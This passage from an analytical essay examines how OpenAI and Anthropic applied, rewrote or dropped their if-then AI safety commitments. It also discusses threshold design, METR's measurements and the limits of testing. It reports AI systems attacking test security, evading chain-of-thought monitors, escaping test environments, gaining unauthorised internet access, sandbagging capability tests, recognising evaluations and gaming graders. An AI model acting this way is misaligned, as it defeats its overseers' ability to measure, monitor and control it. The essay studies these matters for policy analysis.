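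The text allows both readings, so a company that can choose when to make the finding can avoid the harshest consequence without breaking the rule. Outsiders also have no written Critical standard to check OpenAI's work against, because the company described its new controls in announcements and did not add them to the framework.

A practical argument for the milder reading is that a complete halt would also have stopped the further training that helped make Astra safer, including training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also moved safety research into the new secure environments before other work. The need for safety training is a good reason to write a narrower rule, but the 2025 text made no exception for it.

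OpenAI improvised much of the rest. The framework mentioned isolation and automated monitoring as example safeguards for High models, but the 30-minute limit and the extension to all models as capable as Sol were new. The framework also did not specify what evidence would justify restarting a large training run.

It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI later attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, which would have given it strong reasons to tighten security even without a written policy. The steps most clearly tied to the Critical threshold were monitoring all of Astra's tool use, applying the strictest security to it, and pausing whatever did not comply. These steps still delayed OpenAI's work on its most capable model, which is better evidence of commitment than an untested policy.

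### Were the safeguards good enough?

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to decide what that meant. In tests with *jailbreaks*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. About one request in 12 got past Astra's training. OpenAI also had other safeguards, including filters and extra restrictions on accounts it considered risky.

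OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat. It gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks, in which a model could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

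Monitoring was the weakest point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed Astra to behave this way, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

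That defence is partly reasonable, but chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release. The model's better behaviour had to make up for the company's reduced ability to check it, and the framework included no method for weighing one against the other.

### Praise, doubt and a lawsuit

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as an old promise kept. The company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work, he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher there, was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI's reason for releasing the model at all was that defenders could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers reached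 them. (Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its own policy in February, as the next section describes.)

Most of the security experts quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was unconvinced. He said AI companies had been warning everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year but had not put them in place themselves, and he wanted outside oversight. The July breach supports his view, since OpenAI had the means to monitor the model and had not used them.

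Nick Mo, head of another security firm, objected that models with freely downloadable weights already had similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers only made defence harder. If he was right, OpenAI might have had grounds to use its escape clause. It did not invoke the clause in its announcements that August and September, so the episode did not test how the company would behave if a less careful rival were ahead of it.

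Outside pressure on OpenAI to keep its commitments has come mainly through California. In February a watchdog group alleged that the company had violated its own safety commitments, and therefore the state's new AI law, by releasing a coding model. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

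### The rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite because its models were reaching levels that were largely hypothetical when it first drafted the policy in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wanted one framework for safeguards in both training and deployment and planned to involve outside organisations.

There is no sign that the new framework has appeared. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page did not list it among the posts between 7 October and 9 November. In mid-November the company was still rating models High or Critical in the same three areas. It rated both of its new GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, so OpenAI now routinely sells models at the level where the 2025 text requires a halt.

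OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the nearest thing to a replacement. It sets out safeguards for research, use by employees and public release, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The 2025 framework concentrated on the decision to deploy and required safeguards throughout development only for the most dangerous models. The newer approach starts earlier, and OpenAI now monitors everything its most advanced research models do.

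The default has also changed, so nobody has to decide that a model is dangerous before its work stops. If a research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff. If the system that controls these models becomes unavailable, their output stops.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An incident like this is much easier to recognise than a capability level, because it doesn't require an estimate of the model's abilities, but it triggers a pause only after some containment has failed.

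At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all the leading developers adopt common thresholds and prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each one. It argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and Astra had been harder to monitor than its predecessor. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to cross it.

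## What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause?

In September 2023, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to do by itself what OpenAI now proposes for all the leading developers. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it disclosed that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds.

### A pause built into the rule

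The 2023 policy sorted models into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs, named after laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it could act by itself to a limited degree. The safeguards covered the security of the model's weights and how customers could use it.

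The commitment to pause was based on these levels. If a model reached ASL-3 before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models until the safeguards were in place. Someone still had to determine that the model had reached ASL-3, but once they had, the default was to stop.

The first version also had a margin like the one between the town's trigger and its tipping point. Anthropic would test its models every three months, and the tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from the danger level. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) In its changelog for the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, a minor lapse. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish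 the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence, so it could not know how long it had to prepare.

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. By version 2.1, in March 2025, it was promising only to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. The ASL-4 safeguards were still largely undefined in February 2026.

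The policy always had an escape clause, and version 2.0, from October 2024, made it much wider. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Version 2.0 covered any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that this would add little to the risk. An ordinary competitor could meet that condition, and Anthropic would decide whether one had. If it used the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

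### The switch Anthropic made

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established this. Regulators, by contrast, had responded to doubt about Translarna by keeping the existing policy in force for years.

The most visible safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material about weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these, and that the cost of the whole ASL-3 standard was reasonable. This is good evidence that a company will follow its own contingent rule when compliance is affordable. No pause was necessary, so we cannot tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have accepted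 one.

The record has two flaws. Eight days before the switch, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, but the company redefined the standard just before it had to meet it. The second flaw came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the bioweapon classifiers had been switched off for contractors for 11 months, during which the contractors had 133 million exchanges with the models.

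### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped Anthropic's promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The announcement did not mention a pause. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has that freedom without a policy, just as the coastal town's council was free to raise its dike before it passed the ordinance.

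The rewrite split the old safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions. The second matches stricter safeguards to higher capabilities. Anthropic recommends these for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a commitment to publish two kinds of document. One, a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. By April it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, which Anthropic could do even if the research failed. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

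*Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They must also disclose where Anthropic falls short of its recommendations to the industry. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. According to Constantin, the Trust had not requested one by mid-August.

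The revised rule required Anthropic to publish an explanation instead of taking a set action. California's legislators had made a similar choice. Publication can still restrain a company if employees, customers or governments react to what they read, but they have to react each time, whereas the old default did not depend on anyone's reaction.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were ambiguous too, and by the time such trials finish, the company has more powerful models.

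Karnofsky had warned of this limit to quick tests. Anthropic still acted in May 2025 despite the ambiguity. By its own account, the ambiguity weakened its case to other developers and governments, who were unlikely to change course because one firm was unsure. That is a good reason to invest in better tests, or to write into the rule that doubt counts as a crossing, but a much weaker reason to remove the required response to a crossing.

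Some of the ambiguity was also avoidable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of staff who used the model, that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests supported it and there was no public report of the model automating a key field.

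The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would prompt governments and competitors to act together. Instead, the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety at the federal level. A company that pauses alone in those conditions may let a less careful one take the lead.

Version 2's escape clause already addressed that problem. Anthropic could have kept the pause and relied on the clause when a dangerous rival appeared, but it would have had to state publicly that the overall risk was serious and that it was lowering its safeguards anyway. Without the pause, it does not need to invoke the clause. The politics have also shifted since February, and three serious bills are now before Congress. Anthropic might reply that it could not have known this then, and that a pledge to stop should not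 depend on guessing what Congress will do.

Anthropic's strongest reason was that no single company could build the safeguards that the higher levels would probably need. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes a top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. If ASL-4 or ASL-5 required such security, a promise to pause until it was ready would have meant stopping until governments helped. Anthropic could have defined the levels weakly enough to meet them, but it rightly argued that this would defeat the purpose.

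People who had relied on the pledge can still object that it was written for this very situation. A pause matters only when safeguards are not ready, and Anthropic did not limit its 2023 pledge to cases where they soon would be. The company made the promise when a pause was a remote prospect and would have required little sacrifice, then dropped it as the higher levels came closer, as Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency would predict. But Anthropic had also learned something about what was feasible, and a sensible planner revises a plan after learning that it cannot work. The trouble with letting Anthropic amend its own promise is that outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from the new knowledge and how much from the growing sacrifice a pause would require.

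Others had also built on the promise. Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging its rivals' frameworks and helping to inform the later AI laws. In the loss model described earlier, a useful rule could become harmful if breaking it disrupted other people's plans. Nobody has measured that loss in this case, and it may be modest because Google's and OpenAI's policies already had their own escape clauses.

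A fourth argument for the change, missing from the announcement, is that a heavy consequence gives a company a reason not to find that a threshold has been crossed. If the finding means stopping work worth billions of dollars, everyone involved will look harder for evidence against it. (A similar point in the theory of costly overrides concerns penalties so high that nobody would ever accept them.) A company that only has to publish a report has less to lose by being candid.

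The history of the automated research threshold partly fits this argument. Under the old policy, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, but it didn't declare it crossed until the new policy was in force.

### One threshold, several wordings

This threshold exists because AI could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer understand or control it. Anthropic has defined the threshold in several ways, as its changelog and later accounts of the policy show.

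| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI either automates the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerates progress |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds, one for each of these |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, measured in the overall capability of AI and not in researchers' productivity |
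| In force from July 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly helped to cause |

Version 2.0 set the threshold for "dramatically" at a roughly 1,000-fold increase, within one year, in the effective computing power behind the best models. Anthropic estimated that this power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold equals about two years of growth at that rate (35 × 35). A projected increase counted as well as an observed one.

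Anthropic soon had trouble applying the lower of the two thresholds in version 2.1, the automation of entry-level research. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore took the cautious course of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the whole policy.

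The clarification in version 3.1 made the threshold much harder to reach than some readers had assumed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a rough calculation. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of two inputs to better algorithms. If the two inputs matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra guesses that labour now has to increase about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity several times before it doubled the pace of progress.

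The July wording also changed the baseline for judging the pace of progress, from the 2018–2024 average to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress on some index averaged 10 points a year in 2018–2024, and once ran at 15 points a year for an extended time before AI contributed much. Doubling the average would require 20 points a year, and doubling the fastest pace would require 30. The new baseline makes Anthropic less likely to mistake an ordinary good year for the effect of AI, but it also allows more acceleration before the threshold is met.

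Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, that more detailed definitions had replaced simple ones. The detail is welcome because people had read the threshold in two ways. But Anthropic amended a threshold that applies to itself, and did so when its pace of progress was already approaching that threshold.

### The August report and a factor of 1.97

The second Risk Report came out in mid-August 2026, just inside the six-month limit, and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best public model. Anthropic did not plan to release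 Model 2 but was not slowing development more broadly.

On automated research, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before.

METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the earlier pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the number came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and quotes a sentence from the private version in which Anthropic called it "plausible" that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR considered "about two" more informative for the public than "less than two".

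At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes 1.97 years' worth of progress in a year, which falls short of the threshold of 2 by about 11 days' worth. No indicator of AI progress is accurate enough to detect a gap that small. A planner who could read the harbour gauge only roughly would act before the reading reached the trigger level.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low, just as the town's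 sea level could pass 30 cm while the dike was still safe.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR published a broader study on the same day, based on records and interviews that Anthropic provided between August and late October. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

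The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Several of these figures are above the threshold and several below.

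The rule also depends on whether AI explains a substantial part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if the period before October 2025 is the right comparison. A sceptic could answer that this period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which makes the later pace look faster. The policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so twice a slow pace may be well below the threshold.

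In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. The staff estimate is close to Cotra's guess of ten times, but her guess was also rough, so the agreement may be coincidence.

Some observers had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's study. Public models had misled outsiders, since the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included.

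### Who could check the evidence?

Anthropic became more open with METR during 2026, but the public saw less of what METR found. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

For the November study, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with the researchers who could explain them. It kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that there were redactions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up their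 AI research. This may well be true, and would be a reason to withhold them, but the public still has to take METR's word for the number on which the trigger depends. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In Amador, Werning and Angeletos's model of commitment, only the decision-maker sees the state of the world. Anthropic has moved some way from that extreme, since one outsider, METR, can now see much of what the company sees. METR can embarrass Anthropic with a contrary finding, but the policy doesn't give it the power to make the decisive one.

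### The threshold met by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph on automated research:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past. The amended prospectus also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
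- On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a sentence stating that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to conflict with this. In it, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. It adds that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Both documents can be correct, because the system card covers one model while the determination concerns where the whole company's research is heading.

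A trigger based on the company's rate of progress is an awkward fit for an if-then commitment, which is supposed to begin with a capability that a model has. A developer can withhold a model that is too dangerous, but withholding any single model may change little if the trigger is the rate of progress, and the only direct remedy is to slow the research.

Acting on a forecast can restore some of the lead time lost by waiting for measurements. Suppose that a company's models normally gain 10 points a year on an index, and the pace doubles to 20. After three months the index is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which is indistinguishable from error if each score is uncertain by 3 points. After a year the gap is an obvious 10 points, but by then the company has made two years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators".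 Haasnoot and colleagues would accept weak signals for large flood defences for the same reason, to gain lead time.

A forecast is also much harder for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration the company expects from them and when. Anthropic could have made the same determination earlier or later, and readers would have had no grounds to object.

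The determination somewhat supports the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared the crossing once it no longer faced an automatic pause. But Anthropic had other reasons to disclose it. A company that sells shares can be liable for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure more than the safety policy did. The models had also improved since February. And investors may not see the news as bad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, declaring that research is accelerating is partly a way to promote the company to investors.

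### What the policy now requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or to withdraw a model. Zinner sets out what the company plans to do at this point:

- record all critical AI development in the company, and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or by AI systems
- pursue ambitious research on security
- assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour
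- make its own attempts to break its safeguards more productive than those of all the outsiders it pays to report flaws
- describe its progress and findings in Risk Reports, subject to outside review

These measures are worthwhile, particularly the first, since the danger is that people lose track of what AI systems are doing inside the company. But nearly all of them were already goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap in February, when Anthropic did not think it had met the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore adds urgency to existing plans more than it leads to new action. An observer would have had trouble telling from Anthropic's actions alone that a trigger had been reached.

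The more demanding safeguards are among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has consistently argued for joint action. In June, when Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged at the company, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published a warning about AI that builds its own successors. Fortune (2026) described them as urging an industry-wide pause. *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a milder account, in which they wanted the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing. A threshold met at one company has no effect on the others unless governments or competitors choose to respond. That was the hope in 2023, and Anthropic had said in February that it had not been fulfilled.

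In the November filing, Anthropic promised further reports and said it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan, made before the determination that the threshold had been met, to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

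The only measure Anthropic has announced since then to slow development is Amodei's 14-day wait before a new model may help build later ones. Under the 2023 policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

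## Can contingencies written in advance cope with surprises?

Anthropic had listed accelerated AI research as a danger since 2024, so when its own research sped up, it at least had a threshold to debate. Drafters don't always foresee the danger. Three kinds of surprise could make the coastal town's ordinance fail. The sea could rise faster than the engineers forecast and reach the trigger early. The harbour gauge could become unreliable, perhaps because the pier under it is sinking. Or a river could flood the town from inland, which no trigger in the ordinance covers.

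### When the trigger arrives early

For a steadily rising sea, the town subtracts the rise expected during the lead time from the tipping point. Many measures of AI progress grow exponentially, so the margin has to be a ratio. If an indicator doubles every d months and the safeguards take L months to prepare, the trigger must be no higher than

limit ÷ 2^(L/d)

If a developer needs a lead time of 12 months to prepare its safeguards and the indicator doubles every 4 months, the indicator will double three times during that period, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the limit. If the indicator doubles every 3 months, the trigger must be set at one sixteenth. If the developer chose one eighth and the indicator then doubled every 3 months, it would reach the limit nine months after crossing the trigger and would be at twice the limit by the time the safeguards were ready.

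A widely used indicator of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. In January METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. An older set of tasks had given 165 days for the same trend. The highest safe trigger, as a share of the limit, depends on which figure a developer believes:

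| Lead time | Doubling every 165 days | Every 131 days | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22% | 14% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 6 months | 47% | 38% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 months | 68% | 62% | 59% | 50% |

A developer that relied on the 165-day figure and needed a year to prepare would have set its trigger at 22 per cent of the limit. If the true figure was 131 days, its safeguards would be about two and a half months late, even though only METR's set of tasks had changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, puts METR's fit in October 2026 at about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. With a one-year lead time, the trigger could therefore fall anywhere from one eleventh to one fifth of the limit.

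If progress stalls, a developer with a very low trigger will have paid for safeguards it didn't need. It is often better to shorten the lead time. If the indicator doubles every 131 days, a developer that can prepare in six months instead of twelve can wait until the indicator reaches 38 per cent of the limit instead of 14.

The same arithmetic applies to the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. The company later estimated that effective computing power was growing about 35-fold a year, a rate that would use up the margin in half a year. If tests were three months apart, half of that time could pass before anyone noticed.

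Abilities may not grow smoothly either. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a model's average error in predicting text falls steadily as developers add computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of the problems, and then OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent. If the limit had been 25 per cent, a trigger at one eighth of that, about 3 per cent, would have given no warning, because the earlier models were below the trigger and o3 was already past the limit.

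### What task length leaves out

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists other limits. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each task is self-contained and a computer can grade it. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time.

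A developer would also want more than a 50 per cent success rate before trusting an agent with anything important, although a lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Task length has no fixed relation to danger. A model that can do a week of programming may be no help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

Timing is also a problem for a safety rule, because METR publishes a result only once the model is public, and sometimes long after testing began. Outsiders watching this indicator therefore learn nothing about unreleased models.

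### When the tests stop being informative

In January 2026 METR acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. In May it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are long enough. Suppose a developer wants safeguards ready before a model can do a month of expert work, about 160 hours. If the safeguards take a year to prepare and the length of task that models can do doubles every 131 days, the trigger must be set at 23 hours, which is above the range METR can currently measure reliably.

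Readings near the top of the scale are also unreliable. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and later corrected that to 12.0, according to Metavert. On the 131-day trend, the correction equals five weeks of progress. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes, which suggests that some agents were gaming the grading.

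Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. A trigger based on a saturated test stays on permanently. The test can show that a model is no longer clearly safe but not how dangerous it is, which is how Anthropic's biology thresholds became ambiguous. Harder tests help, but people have to write and check them, and each one becomes saturated sooner when models improve faster.

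A test can also fail because the model recognises it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it had become more common by February 2026 for models to distinguish tests from real use.

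A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and when the researchers manipulated that belief, the model behaved better if it believed it was in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

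That result is about a model's conduct, but most thresholds are based on ability. A model can defeat a capability test only by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one of the same team's tests, o3 found a document saying that models might not be deployed if they were too good at chemistry, and its written reasoning included a plan to get some questions wrong. Although the test was contrived, the rule gave the model a reason to lower its score, much as Kydland and Prescott's simulated firms changed their behaviour when the government changed the tax credit.

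OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a subject for research. If it occurs, staff should find a test that overcomes it or assume the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved. This is sensible, but it depends on someone detecting the sandbagging.

Drafters can also decide beforehand what happens when an indicator fails. The town's ordinance could require work on the dike to begin if the gauge becomes unreliable and the council hasn't agreed on a replacement within a year. The council would then have a reason to maintain the gauge. Similarly, a safety policy that treats an uninformative test as a crossed threshold would give the developer a reason to pay for better tests. These rules would cause more false alarms, though, and a developer that has too many will probably rewrite the policy.

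### Can a planner allow for the unimagined?

Economists usually describe uncertainty as a list of possible states of the world, with a probability for each. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that such a list cannot represent a person who has never thought of something.

Take a council that has never thought of river floods. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini make three assumptions about being unaware:

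- If the council is unaware of something, it does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- The council never knows that it is unaware of river floods in particular, since to know that it would have to have thought of them.
- If the council is unaware of river floods, it is also unaware of being unaware of them.

Let A be the statement "the council is unaware of river floods". By the second assumption the council never knows A, so "the council does not know A" is true in every state. If A is true, then by the third assumption the council is unaware of A, and so by the first it does not know that it does not know A. But the standard model assumes that people know everything that is true in every state, so the council must know that it does not know A. This is a contradiction, so A cannot be true, and in the model the council is always aware of river floods.

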